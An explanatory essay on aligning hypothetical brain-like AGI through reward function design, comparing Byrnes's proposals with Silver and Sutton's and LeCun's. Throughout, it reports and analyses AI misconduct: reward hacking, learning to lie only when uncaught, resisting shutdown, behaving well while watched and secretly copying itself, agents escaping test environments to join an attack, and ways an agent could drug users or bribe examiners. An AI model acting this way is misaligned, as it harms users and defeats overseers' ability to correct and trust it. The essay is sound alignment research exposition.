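# Hand-designed reward functions as the main way to align brain-like AGI

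## How a brain-like AGI would come by its drives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means software that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A brain-like AGI is a hypothetical version that learns and plans with the same kinds of algorithms as the human brain. The idea interests AI safety researchers because the brain appears to contain a fairly small piece of machinery that marks some events as good, such as eating when hungry, and others as bad, such as pain. Engineers who copied the brain's learning algorithms would have to write a counterpart to that machinery in code, called the reward function. Aligning an AGI means giving it the motivations its designers intended, and one proposal holds that the main way to align a brain-like AGI is to write its reward function well.

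Much of the detailed thinking about brain-like AGI comes from Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher who first published his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* in 2022 and substantially revised it in January 2026. His announcement of the revision, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), describes a "reward function slot" in the source code of any future brain-like AGI, where programmers can put whatever they like. Byrnes thinks the wrong code would produce an AGI that does not care whether people live or die, and says nobody yet knows what the right code is.

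### Whether anyone will build one

Today's strongest AI systems are agents built on large language models. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), an essay by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, explains that such models learn mostly from huge volumes of text, and that a final round of training rewards helpful, harmless behavior. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments without written instructions. It scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Even if he is right, brain-like AGI may not exist yet, because the term refers to a particular kind of algorithm, and other kinds could also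 reach AGI.

Byrnes expects the field to move to a brain-like design. He knows this is a minority forecast. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guessed that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as lying on a smooth path to superintelligence. He disagrees because he thinks human intelligence rests on one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm, centered on the cortex, that differs from language models and is more powerful. He repeated this argument in *My AGI safety research* (2026), a review he posted on December 4. He expects the move in 5 to 25 years, or maybe more, or maybe less.

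Objections to Byrnes's view vary in strength. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that laboratories turn to a new design only when scaling up the old one stops improving results, and scaling still improves language models. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who had modeled the basal ganglia (deep brain structures involved in choosing actions), also thought language models were missing something, but expected AGI to be a language model with "some extra stuff stapled" on. *My research agenda and work* likewise bets on language models with added systems for continuous learning and executive function, though it allows that Byrnes's design could overtake them. Results like Astra's favor the language-model side because each success gives laboratories less reason to look elsewhere, although they don't show that the cortex's algorithm has nothing further to offer. Arguments about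 a brain-like AGI's reward function therefore apply only if somebody builds one, but a hybrid machine might need such a function too.

### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into regions that start out useless and become useful only by learning, and regions that work from birth. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he includes in the first group the cortex, the striatum (a group of structures beneath the cortex), the cerebellum at the back of the head, the hippocampus and the amygdala. He calls this group the learning subsystem and estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the brain. The cortex and striatum together take up about 80% of the human brain's volume, and the cerebellum about 10%. The rest of the brain, which he calls the steering subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem.

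Even if the cortex learns from scratch, genes supply its learning rules, its large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each part learns. On Byrnes's hypothesis, they do not supply its content. A newborn's cortex sends out signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, much as a new flash drive holds no useful data until someone writes to it. Over the following years, the cortex builds a world-model, a vast unlabeled record of how things are and what leads to what.

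The steering subsystem contains many specific rules, much like a company's business software. *Two subsystems*, the next installment, gives hunger as an example. When an animal is underfed, innate circuits make it feel hungry, begin rewarding the cortex for getting food, slow growth and fertility, and reduce pain. Some circuits act without the cortex. Mice, for example, have a brainstem detector for approaching birds that feeds directly into a circuit for running away. This makes sense because a mouse that had to learn to flee could die the first time it failed.

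In a future AGI, the reward function would matter mainly as the training signal. Byrnes argues that human and squirrel cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms, and that squirrels learn to bury nuts while people learn to seek status largely because their steering circuits reward different things. Similarly, one learning algorithm can master chess or Go, depending on the data and reward it receives. Each component of the reward function is an innate drive. Getting out of debt is not an innate drive, because no hypothalamic circuit contains the concept of debt. Goals like this form over years as learned concepts become associated with what the drives reward.

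Engineers would write an AGI's steering subsystem, and they would not have to copy the human one. Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive probably has to be there from the start, because an agent that knows nothing has no other reason to explore. But a developer in a hurry could leave out the drives that underlie love, guilt and fairness, since high-functioning sociopaths appear to lack some of them and are still intelligent. Programmers could also write drives that no animal has had, such as one for raising a company's bank balance or for inventing a better solar cell. Byrnes expects developers to use drives like these by default, and to include human social drives only if someone first works out how those operate and then persuades the developers to use them.

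According to Byrnes, the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago, and fruit flies have a learning region of their own. He calls the old "triune brain" theory rubbish, though his scheme looks similar at first. In that theory, evolution laid a limbic system over a reptilian brain and then a neocortex over both.

Neuroscientists also dispute his division, to the extent that they discuss it. Byrnes admits that he can't tell how mainstream it is, because few people in the field ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He sees an ally in the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, who has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. His list of probable opponents includes evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution gave the mind specialized innate modules. Other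 researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that the cortex has useful behavior already in place at birth.

The evidence favors Byrnes's view but doesn't settle the matter. He cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, which found that the cortex does not control a newborn's eye, face, head and limb movements and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But that finding concerns movement, and a cortex that doesn't yet control the limbs might still have inborn ways of sorting visual input. These are hard to test for, because even a three-month-old has had about 4 million waking seconds to learn. Another argument concerns the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that seem to mix nearby inputs partly at random. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it could hardly specify each connection, and whatever receives the cells' signals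 has to learn what they mean. Byrnes makes the same argument about the hippocampus and many areas of the cortex.

Recent surveys of cell types across the whole mouse brain found the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum repeat much the same cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint, interprets this as evidence of a learning subsystem that grows by copying a module and a steering subsystem that grows by adding custom parts, one for each drive or reflex. Byrnes inspired the preprint and helped with the writing, so its interpretation doesn't independently confirm his view, although the cell surveys do. Repeated modules are what one would expect of a general learning system, but they don't prove that it starts without innate knowledge.

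Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026) summarizes a talk by Shenhav, whose laboratory studies decision-making and cognitive control. His models work for constrained laboratory tasks but have trouble with ordinary life, such as driving while adjusting the radio and talking to a child in the back seat. Shenhav suggested that the brain may not represent goals explicitly. This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's account, in which innate drives and learned concepts together produce explicit goals such as getting out of debt.

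Engineers could build a blank learner with hand-written reward code even if the human cortex does not start out blank. But if Byrnes is wrong and the newborn cortex already holds evolved concepts or preferences, human kindness would depend less on the reward function than he supposes. Engineers could then no longer rely on humans as a precedent, because reward code alone would have to do more in a machine than it does in a person.

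### One decision, step by step

Byrnes has in mind a family of algorithms called actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means learning from reward. It is model-based when the agent uses a world-model to foresee where a plan would lead before carrying it out. In the actor-critic form, the actor comes up with plans and acts on them, and the critic, or value function, learns to estimate how much reward a thought or plan will lead to. Byrnes thinks that in the brain the cortex serves as actor and world-model, the striatum performs most of the critic's function, and the hypothalamus and brainstem hold the reward function. He also thinks the brain runs a variation that nobody has yet invented in software, so the textbook version below is a simplification.

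Suppose an agent runs a small laboratory, and its engineers have written a single reward rule. A test bench measures each new solar cell, and the code gives reward in proportion to any improvement on the best cell so far. The agent has an unfinished cell, and its world-model proposes baking it hotter than usual and then measuring it. The value function rates this plan at 4 and baking the cell in the usual way at 2.5, so the agent turns up the furnace.

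Only now does the reward function have anything to respond to. The bench records a small improvement, and the code sends out a reward signal of 1. The agent also finds itself in a new situation, holding a better cell and a recipe that it could refine further, and the value function rates that situation at 6. The original rating of 4 turns out to have been too low. A standard rule, known as temporal-difference learning, corrects it:

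V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

V is the value function's estimate for the plan the agent chose, here 4. The reward signal that arrived, r, is 1, and V′ (read "V prime"), the estimate for the situation that followed, is 6. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward; here it is 0.9. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single surprise can move the estimate; here it is 0.1. The arrow means that the result replaces the old V.

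The reward plus the discounted estimate of what comes next is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. Subtracting the old estimate of 4 leaves a surprise, or prediction error, of 2.4. Adding one tenth of that to the old estimate gives a new V of 4.24, so the agent is now slightly keener on hot baking.

Applied many times, the rule carries credit backward from rewards to whatever tends to precede them. When the agent next orders chemicals for a hot bake, V′ in the update for ordering is 4.24, so the value of ordering rises too. The agent can thus come to want a full chemical cupboard or a free furnace, though no engineer wrote either into the reward function. If r is always 0 and the estimates start at 0, every prediction error is also 0, so an agent that never receives reward never acquires a preference. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, which he says would make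 random moves forever if its reward were fixed at zero.

### Where the value function and the reward function part

The value function picks the plan. During that decision, the reward code ran only after the agent had acted, on a result the bench could measure, and it affected the agent's next choice only through the update. The designers' wishes therefore go through two translations before they reach the agent's behavior, first into reward code and then, through experience, into learned values. Either translation can go wrong, and *The technical alignment problem*, part of Byrnes's series, treats the two failures separately.

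Specification gaming, also called reward hacking or outer misalignment, happens when an agent scores well on its reward function in a way the function's author did not intend. Byrnes retells an old story about a Soviet shoe factory whose managers earned a bonus for the number of shoes they made from a limited supply of leather, so they made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. The managers understood the rule perfectly, but it rewarded the number of shoes made, while the planners wanted the population to have shoes to wear. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* describes a boat-racing game in which an AI that earned reward for points spun in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race.

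In goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment, the reward function may be sound, but the learned values diverge from it in new situations. In Byrnes's example, Tessa punches you in the stomach, and you mistake her for her identical twin, Jessa. Your innate drives worked as they should, because the punch hurt and the pain counted as bad. But you blamed the wrong person, so you flinch the next time Jessa walks in.

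The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside because either can produce the same behavior. Suppose an agent is penalized whenever its overseers catch it lying, and it learns to lie only when it won't be caught. If the code penalizes only the lies that overseers detect, the agent has gamed the specification and engineers need to rewrite the code. If the code could somehow penalize every lie, but the overseers happened to catch every lie the agent told in training, then the code was fine and the agent drew the wrong lesson from it. The engineers would have to change the agent's experience instead.

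The problem is worst when an AGI comes up with new ideas, which is also when it would be most useful. A value function learns from situations the agent has already met, and it rates a new idea by its resemblance to old ones. An agent clever enough to think of things nobody has thought of before will repeatedly rely on its value function to rate ideas it was not trained on. Byrnes's examples of such ideas range from inventing something new to killing the operator.

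These problems are not failures to understand what people want. In an essay for The Transmitter, Zador says that a system knows about a harm when its internal workings register it, and cares about the harm when that information changes its behavior. His example is from July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's language-model agents left their test environments and joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," but continued when another agent urged it to.

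Language models acquire much of their ordinary good conduct by imitation, since training them to predict what people write also trains them to write it. By contrast, watching people behave well would improve a brain-like agent's world-model, and so its predictions of what decent people do, but the update rule would not raise the value it assigns to behaving that way unless reward followed at some point. Any wish to behave well would therefore have to trace back to the code that computes the reward, much as human kindness, on Byrnes's account, traces back to innate social drives.

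## The case that the reward function is the main lever

If all of a brain-like AGI's desires trace back to its reward code, engineers who want it to mean well should work hardest on that code. Byrnes draws this conclusion in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), where he calls the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point". He imagines that someone has worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and has built a powerful AGI on the same principles. It pursues its goals with no concern for anyone, lying and covering its tracks to reach them. In this scenario, attempts to pause AI development have already failed, and other groups are probably no more than a year or two behind. The programmers ask Byrnes what reward function they should write instead.

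Adam Marblestone, who studies what neuroscience and AI can learn from each other, takes a similar position in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay for Asterisk. In 2016 he proposed that evolution gave the brain many specialized training signals, which teach parts of the cortex what the animal will need. He now divides AI research into three ingredients: architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two but left training signals "deeply underexplored". He names Beren Millidge as one of the few others who connect this picture of the brain with AI alignment. His support isn't fully independent, since he adopts Byrnes's framework and Byrnes thanks him for reading drafts.

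### From a few lines of code to kindness

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes describes reward functions as a tiny part of the source code with a massive influence on what the AI ends up doing. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. It learns to win because it gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If a programmer swaps the two signs and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, it learns to lose. Losing takes skill when the opponent is also trying to lose, so Byrnes reasons that if the original program became superhuman at Reversi, the altered one would become superhuman at a different game, "Anti-Reversi".

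The Reversi example is good evidence that a small edit can change a lot. It is weaker evidence that designers can get what they want, because Reversi has a clear rule for who wins, which a programmer can copy into the reward function. Nobody has a comparable rule for treating people well. Byrnes guesses that such a rule would be short. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he estimates that the human genome builds compassion and norm-following into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of readable Python code. Nobody has yet identified this part of the reward function in the brain, so the estimate rests on his theory of how these drives work.

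Byrnes thinks AGI designers would have an advantage over evolution because they would write the reward function themselves. Evolution could influence human behavior only indirectly, in two steps. It shaped innate drives over many generations, and those drives then shaped each person's desires over a lifetime. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who is more pessimistic than Byrnes, often uses evolution as an analogy for training an AI, and Byrnes reads him as expecting both steps to apply to AGI. Byrnes expects only the second, because programmers would choose the drives directly. He says that one step is "probably better" than two, though he still thinks nobody knows how to get that step right.

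The claim that all of an agent's wants grow from its reward function is harder to accept, because people seem to pick up many of their wants from one another. Byrnes gives the example of someone who sees a man named Ahmed stand in a queue and come away with ice cream. She learns that queuing leads to ice cream and may join the queue if she already likes ice cream, but the observation alone gives her no reason to. Most people also absorb wants from those around them, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that make fitting in feel good. An AGI without those drives would learn facts from watching people but would not adopt their wants.

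Byrnes uses the same reasoning against the popular suggestion that developers should raise an AGI in a loving human family. In *Two paths forward*, the twelfth post of his introductory series, he points out that people have tried raising wolves and chimpanzees this way, and that the stories often end with someone losing a limb. He quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "Kindness is not sneezed into an AI by miraculous contagion from its programmers." Children respond to kind parents because evolution built that response into them, so engineers would have to build it into an AGI.

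Some laboratory evidence supports this part of the argument. Byrnes notes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that neuroscientists have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. Marblestone cites Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant for mice and drive them to seek company, and David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech, which found one that controls when mice mate. He adds that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to its own part of the fly's learning center, so even a tiny brain seems to use many separate teaching signals.

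These findings make it likely that innate circuits drive much of the social behavior of mice. Byrnes expects the same of humans, but a mouse seeking company is very different from a person wanting justice for strangers. Some people also dispute his premise that the brain has a reward function at all. When a reader asked about this, Byrnes answered that much of the controversy is over how broadly to define reinforcement learning. The brain doesn't run the algorithms that AI researchers now call reinforcement learning, but psychologists used the term long before them for any learning in which animals repeat what has worked out well.

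### The existence proof

The argument so far gives a reason to think that the reward function matters, but not that a safe one exists. Humans have innate drives that sometimes produce compassion, helpfulness and respect for norms. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes treats human social instincts as an apparent existence proof that some reward functions lead to agents that are not ruthless. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* argues more broadly that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if humans can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds.

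Marblestone mentions a related idea from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who has said he is growing more optimistic about alignment because maternal instinct lets a baby mammal strongly control a far more intelligent and powerful mother. Marblestone calls the idea "wacky-sounding" but thinks Byrnes's framework could turn it into a research program. Researchers could compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts to find what causes the difference.

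The existence proof depends heavily on the AGI being "sufficiently human-like", and Byrnes has listed several ways it might not be. It probably wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community. Neuroscientists probably won't recover every human social circuit, and he thinks it may be more realistic to hope for the 20% of them that account for 80% of human social behavior. An AGI might also have ten times as many virtual neurons as a human brain could hold, and he doesn't know whether greater intelligence would change its motives. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and motives among people, and cites the mathematician Emmy Noether as brilliant and good and the physicist William Shockley as brilliant and contemptible.

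Because an AGI won't resemble humans in every respect, its designers can't predict its behavior just by looking at people. They need to understand how innate drives combine with experience to form a person's morality, which Byrnes says would take a textbook that nobody has written. Byrnes writes that "at least a few humans turn out wise and kind", but people with much the same drives also turn out cruel. Human history shows at most that reward functions roughly like the human one can work in creatures of roughly human ability who live among their equals.

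### What the lever would let designers do

Byrnes and others who favor this approach expect reward code to give designers several kinds of control. No brain-like AGI exists yet, so nobody has tested these kinds of control on one. Researchers have shown that artificial agents learn different behavior when their reward changes, and that some rodent drives have their own brain circuits, but the rest of the case relies on argument.

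One expected benefit of a hand-designed reward function is that people could read it. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts that a good reward function for a brain-like AGI will look "kinda like legible Python code" rather than like a trained neural network whose workings nobody understands. The agent's world-model would be much harder to inspect. People might manage to decipher one entry, but there would be millions, and they would change as the agent learned. A company that kept stopping its AGI to check them could lose out to a careless rival. The reward code would be much smaller and would change only when somebody edited it.

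Byrnes's own plans would make the reward function harder to read. To reproduce human social drives, he would use machine-learning classifiers to detect faces and speech, and the code would also need access to the AGI's learned concepts of human emotions. A programmer could read the line that calls a face detector without knowing what the detector will classify as a face. Even if programmers could read the whole reward function, they couldn't tell from it what the agent would learn.

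Designers could also leave drives out. Byrnes thinks that compassion and spite come from one brain circuit, which responds in opposite ways to friends and enemies. If so, a programmer could permanently set the circuit to treat everyone as a friend, and the AGI would never enjoy anyone's suffering. He isn't worried that such an AGI would fail to stand up to bullies, since sympathy for their victims would be reason enough. However, he thinks that human compassion works partly by briefly simulating what the other person feels, and an AGI with no capacity for spite might simulate spiteful people badly. Designers might therefore have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training. The rodent findings make it plausible that some drives can be separated, but Byrnes's claim that compassion and spite can be separated in this way is a hypothesis.

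Designers could also adjust the strength of each drive. Suppose an AGI gets reward whenever it believes a person is feeling good. If that drive overwhelms all its others, Byrnes fears it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. If the drive is extremely weak, it has no effect. He concludes that there should be a range in between where sympathy matters without overwhelming the other drives. He concedes that this argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows where the range is. The range might not exist, since a drive could go from negligible to dominant with nothing useful in between. Byrnes suspects people differ in personality partly because their innate drives differ in strength, and he hopes to use the large literature on personality to learn what each setting does.

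Finally, designers could choose whose approval the AGI cares about. Parents can't stop a teenager from admiring the wrong people, but engineers could train a classifier to recognize selected people on video and make only their approval rewarding. Byrnes sees a weakness here too. If the chosen person is Hugh, the AGI will have done honest work on only some of the occasions when he approves, but he will express approval on all of them. The AGI would therefore probably learn to come across well to Hugh, by lying if necessary. The programmers would have much less control over how the AGI won approval than over whose approval it sought.

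### Two routes

Byrnes sees two broad ways to align a brain-like AGI. In *Two paths forward*, he calls them controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI.

Designers of a controlled AGI decide in advance what it should want, such as to do whatever its user asks or to design a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe. They use the reward function, tools for reading the AGI's internal state and any other available technique to give it that motive. Designers of a social-instinct AGI work out which innate drives lie behind human social and moral feelings, remove or weaken the ones they dislike, and install the rest, without deciding in advance what goals the AGI will have. They would trust the AGI because they understood the process that produced its goals, much as someone might trust a well-brought-up person without knowing all their plans.

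The reward function matters more on the social-instinct route. In his review of 2025, Byrnes describes the controlled route as intervening on the AGI's desires and the social-instinct route as intervening on the reward function that produces them. On the controlled route, engineers would plant a desire at a particular moment and hope it survived as the AGI learned more and thought of new options, which worries Byrnes. He is also unnerved by how alien such a motivation system would be, since no agent has ever had one like it. He came to see the routes as two points on a spectrum, but says this hasn't helped him much.

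He prefers the social-instinct route. When he revised his series in January 2026, he was "relatively more optimistic" about it, partly because there is no example of a controlled AGI in nature. In his later *Notes*, he says he is much more pessimistic about the controlled route. He still recommends research on both because nobody knows whether either is feasible, and because they can be combined. For example, designers of a controlled AGI might add social drives as extra protection against wildly unexpected behavior.

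He is not confident in the route he prefers. His biggest worry about social instincts is that they may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives in a human society and never becomes much more powerful than the people around it. An AGI would probably meet none of these conditions for long. He says both routes feel like "a hacky mess".

The plan Byrnes currently likes best is a variation on the social-instinct route. He says, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but adds that the alternatives seem worse. The AGI would be what he calls a truth-seeking disagreeable nerd. Besides edited social drives, it would have an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding things. Byrnes hopes it would come to take pride in being honest and clear with people, as he believes he did. It would study how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and tell people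 what it found. He admits he may be drawn to the plan because it is modeled on his own temperament.

### The missing code

Byrnes admits that nobody, including him, yet knows what safe reward code would look like. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says that safe reward code may not exist, and that if so, he would want researchers to find that out.

Engineers who train game-playing agents today can correct their mistakes by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, adjust the reward function or the training environment, and try again. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes argues that this will work for quite a while and then fail suddenly, because an AI that plans well enough will treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle to plan around. It might behave well while it was being watched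 and secretly copy itself elsewhere. If he is right, designers can't expect to find a safe reward function by trial and error on a powerful AGI, and would need good reasons to trust one before training.

Byrnes's rough formula is that the right innate social drives plus the right life experience give an AGI good values, so his plans include training environments as well as reward functions. But he gives experience a smaller role than many people would, because an AGI will sooner or later leave the surroundings its programmers designed, act in the real world and keep learning there. He compares this to children who move to a distant city and drop the habits they learned at home. As a starting point, he suggests that designers mostly forget about the AGI's childhood and concentrate on how its innate drives will play out in the real world.

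But he adds that people who grow up in very different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life, and that an AGI might not have time to outgrow its upbringing before it did something irreversible, such as rewriting itself to lock in its early desires. In a 2017 paper, Jilk and colleagues proposed that developers first install human social drives in an AGI and then raise it in a loving family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as far as life experience goes, but he doubts that it is practical. He roughly estimates that a brain-like AGI might think a thousand times faster than a person, so it could live through 20 years of experience in a week. Thousands of hours of conversation with human parents would take up most of the training time, and developers who skipped them would get ahead. He would rather let the AGI learn mainly by watching videos of people, which it could play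 at high speed.

### A neglected question

Byrnes complains that the two fields best placed to find a good reward function have shown little interest in doing so. He says a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be and the rest on how to maximize it. Neuroscientists who work with AI likewise focus on how the cortex and basal ganglia learn from reward. He says almost none study the reward function itself, which would mean studying the hypothalamus and brainstem.

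Byrnes's criticism of reinforcement learning has support from within the field. The chapter *Reward Function Design in Reinforcement Learning* says that mainstream research has been preoccupied with learning algorithms and has treated the reward signal as given, and argues that it is time to revisit reward design. Byrnes acknowledges some existing work of this kind, including curiosity drives, reward shaping (extra rewards that guide an agent toward its goal) and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from someone's behavior. But he thinks researchers need dozens more ideas, and that the field doesn't yet have the concepts to explain how human social drives work.

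His criticism of neuroscience is fair only in its narrow form. Dulac's and Anderson's laboratories study the circuits he cares about, and he relies on such work himself. His complaint is that too few people ask how those circuits would look as code, and what goals a learning algorithm would develop if it ran on them. Marblestone thinks that answering these questions would take large brain-mapping projects, new research groups, and probably more than a few years.

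One reader of Byrnes's proposal argued that reward function design is neglected for language models too. Their training already ends with reinforcement learning, but the reader said most alignment research examines the results of the few methods in use and seldom tests different reward functions. If so, a field of reward function design could study language models now, before brain-like AGI exists.

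Byrnes is most critical of people who are trying to build the kind of agents he fears, including David Silver and Rich Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers who, like him, expect such agents to overtake language models. He calls their treatment of reward functions cursory and flawed, but gives them credit for having a proposal, which most of their colleagues lack.

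## The case that simple rewards and experience are enough

The proposal that Byrnes finds cursory comes from a short book chapter, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). Silver and Sutton predict that AI agents will soon learn mainly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, and will plan with a world-model that they keep correcting. Byrnes says he agrees with that part, and he expects a similar machine. But Silver and Sutton also think designers can base rewards on things they already know how to measure, and can fix mistakes as they appear. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published a brain-inspired design in 2022 and also expected a fairly short list of built-in drives to produce a machine that people could steer.

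### Rewards from measured results

Silver and Sutton object to training language models on people's ratings of their answers, because a rater usually judges an answer before anyone has seen what it leads to. An expert might approve a cake recipe, for example, without baking the cake. An agent that learns from such ratings gets no credit for a good idea its raters fail to appreciate, so their understanding limits what it can discover.

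Silver and Sutton propose what they call grounded rewards, which are based on the measured consequences of an agent's actions. A health assistant could be rewarded based on its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and an agent looking for stronger materials based on their tensile strength. People's reports can count too if they describe results, such as whether a cake they ate was tasty.

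"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives AlphaProof as one example. AlphaProof is a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form that software can check. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports the paper's claim that by observing the consequences of its actions, an agent can learn things its teachers never showed it. The example provides little evidence about safety, because there is no equivalent of proof-checking software for determining whether a person is living well.

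Silver and Sutton accept that an agent pursuing one fixed signal would be hard to steer toward whatever its user wants. They suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If the user asked for help getting fit, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user asked to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. In what they call bi-level optimization, the agent would learn to increase its current reward at the lower level, while another process at the upper level would adjust the network to increase the user's satisfaction.

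Byrnes, who isn't sure he has understood the proposal as they meant it, pictures it with 100 measured signals, each multiplied by a weight:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀₀s₁₀₀

Here r is the reward signal, each s is a measurement, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profits, and each w is the weight given to that measurement. The agent tries to raise r. The user has two buttons, "good" and "bad", and a second, smaller learning algorithm changes the weights in response. For example, if a fitness assistant pushed its user to exhaustion, the user would press "bad" and the weight on step count would fall.

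### Why they think mistakes are fixable

Silver and Sutton think this ability to adjust makes a badly chosen reward less dangerous. They argue that if an AI tried to make as many paperclips as possible, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example, people would show concern long before the paperclips had used up the Earth's resources, and the reward function would change in response. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody exploits them. On this view, Soviet planners could have changed the shoe factory's bonus once the tiny shoes appeared. Silver and Sutton add that, as with human goals, there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

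They also expect an agent that keeps learning to cope better with change than one whose programming is fixed. It could work around broken hardware, adjust to a pandemic, or notice that its behavior was upsetting people and stop. They admit such agents would bring new risks. People would have fewer chances to step in when an agent acted alone for long periods, and an agent that had moved away from human ways of thinking might be harder to understand.

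Finally, Silver and Sutton argue that the physical world may slow down AI self-improvement. For example, a drug designed by an AI still has to go through trials, which take time. But they also want agents to plan inside a world-model, which would let the agents test many ideas without waiting for real-world results. AlphaProof practiced on software and needed no physical experiments. An agent trying to copy itself to another computer, or to persuade someone to help it, wouldn't need slow physical trials either.

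### LeCun's built-in discomfort

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a position paper, proposes an agent that tries to minimize a number representing its discomfort. This number works like a reward signal with the sign reversed. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of the design. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and computes the agent's immediate discomfort, which includes damage to the agent and breaches of behavioral rules that engineers have coded in. The critic is trainable and predicts future intrinsic cost, much as a value function predicts future reward.

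The solar-cell agent's reward code ran only after the agent had acted. LeCun's intrinsic cost can also score situations that the world-model predicts, so coded rules can serve as guardrails that steer the agent away from a plan before it tries it. Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a kitchen. The route past a hot stove costs 1 for time and 5 for heat, and the long way round costs 3 for time, so the robot goes the long way. If furniture raised the cost of the long way to 8, the robot would walk past the stove. Because the module produces a single number, a large enough reduction in other costs can outweigh a guardrail, unless engineers set the penalty for breaking it higher than any possible reduction.

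Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes LeCun's suggestions for what the module might contain. Pain, hunger and an instinctive fear of extreme heat would protect a robot, and curiosity would make it explore. It would also enjoy human company and praise, and find human pain unpleasant. LeCun wants the module to be closed to both the agent's own learning and outside changes, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

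LeCun therefore wants to freeze the reward, while Silver and Sutton want to keep adjusting it. Freezing it protects the agent's drives from tampering but also preserves any mistakes its designers made. If people can adjust the reward, they can correct those mistakes, but the agent then has a reason to influence the corrections. Byrnes's objections to the two designs are similar to these.

### High scores that nobody wanted

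In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes asks how a very capable agent could raise each reward that Silver and Sutton suggest. A fitness assistant could force its user to exercise forever on pain of death, and stop the user from switching it off. If its reward depended on steps recorded by a wearable tracker, it could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. It could increase sleep by drugging the user. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could steal money for tutors or bribe whoever ran the exam.

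Byrnes thinks adding the user's feelings to the reward doesn't solve this. An agent rewarded when people say they are satisfied can force them to say so, and one rewarded for signs of happiness can alter people so that they show more of them. Bi-level optimization helps only if at least one setting of the 100 weights is safe, and Byrnes thinks none is.

The objection depends on how much the agent can do. A fitness assistant that can only send messages can't force anyone to exercise, and user feedback might keep it useful for years. Byrnes accepts that agents like this could make a lot of money. His argument is about agents that can make and carry out ambitious plans in the world, the kind Silver and Sutton say they want to build.

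Byrnes considers whether a shorter deadline would help, such as rewarding an agent for its user's fitness over the next hour. The agent would have less reason to take control of anyone, but it would also lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton offer as a main benefit. Byrnes agrees with them that AGI probably needs long-term goals. He points out that other DeepMind researchers, working on a training method called MONA, regard effective strategies that people don't understand as a danger, while Silver and Sutton regard them as the benefit of learning from consequences. Byrnes thinks both groups are describing the same thing, since people can't easily check a plan that no human would have thought of.

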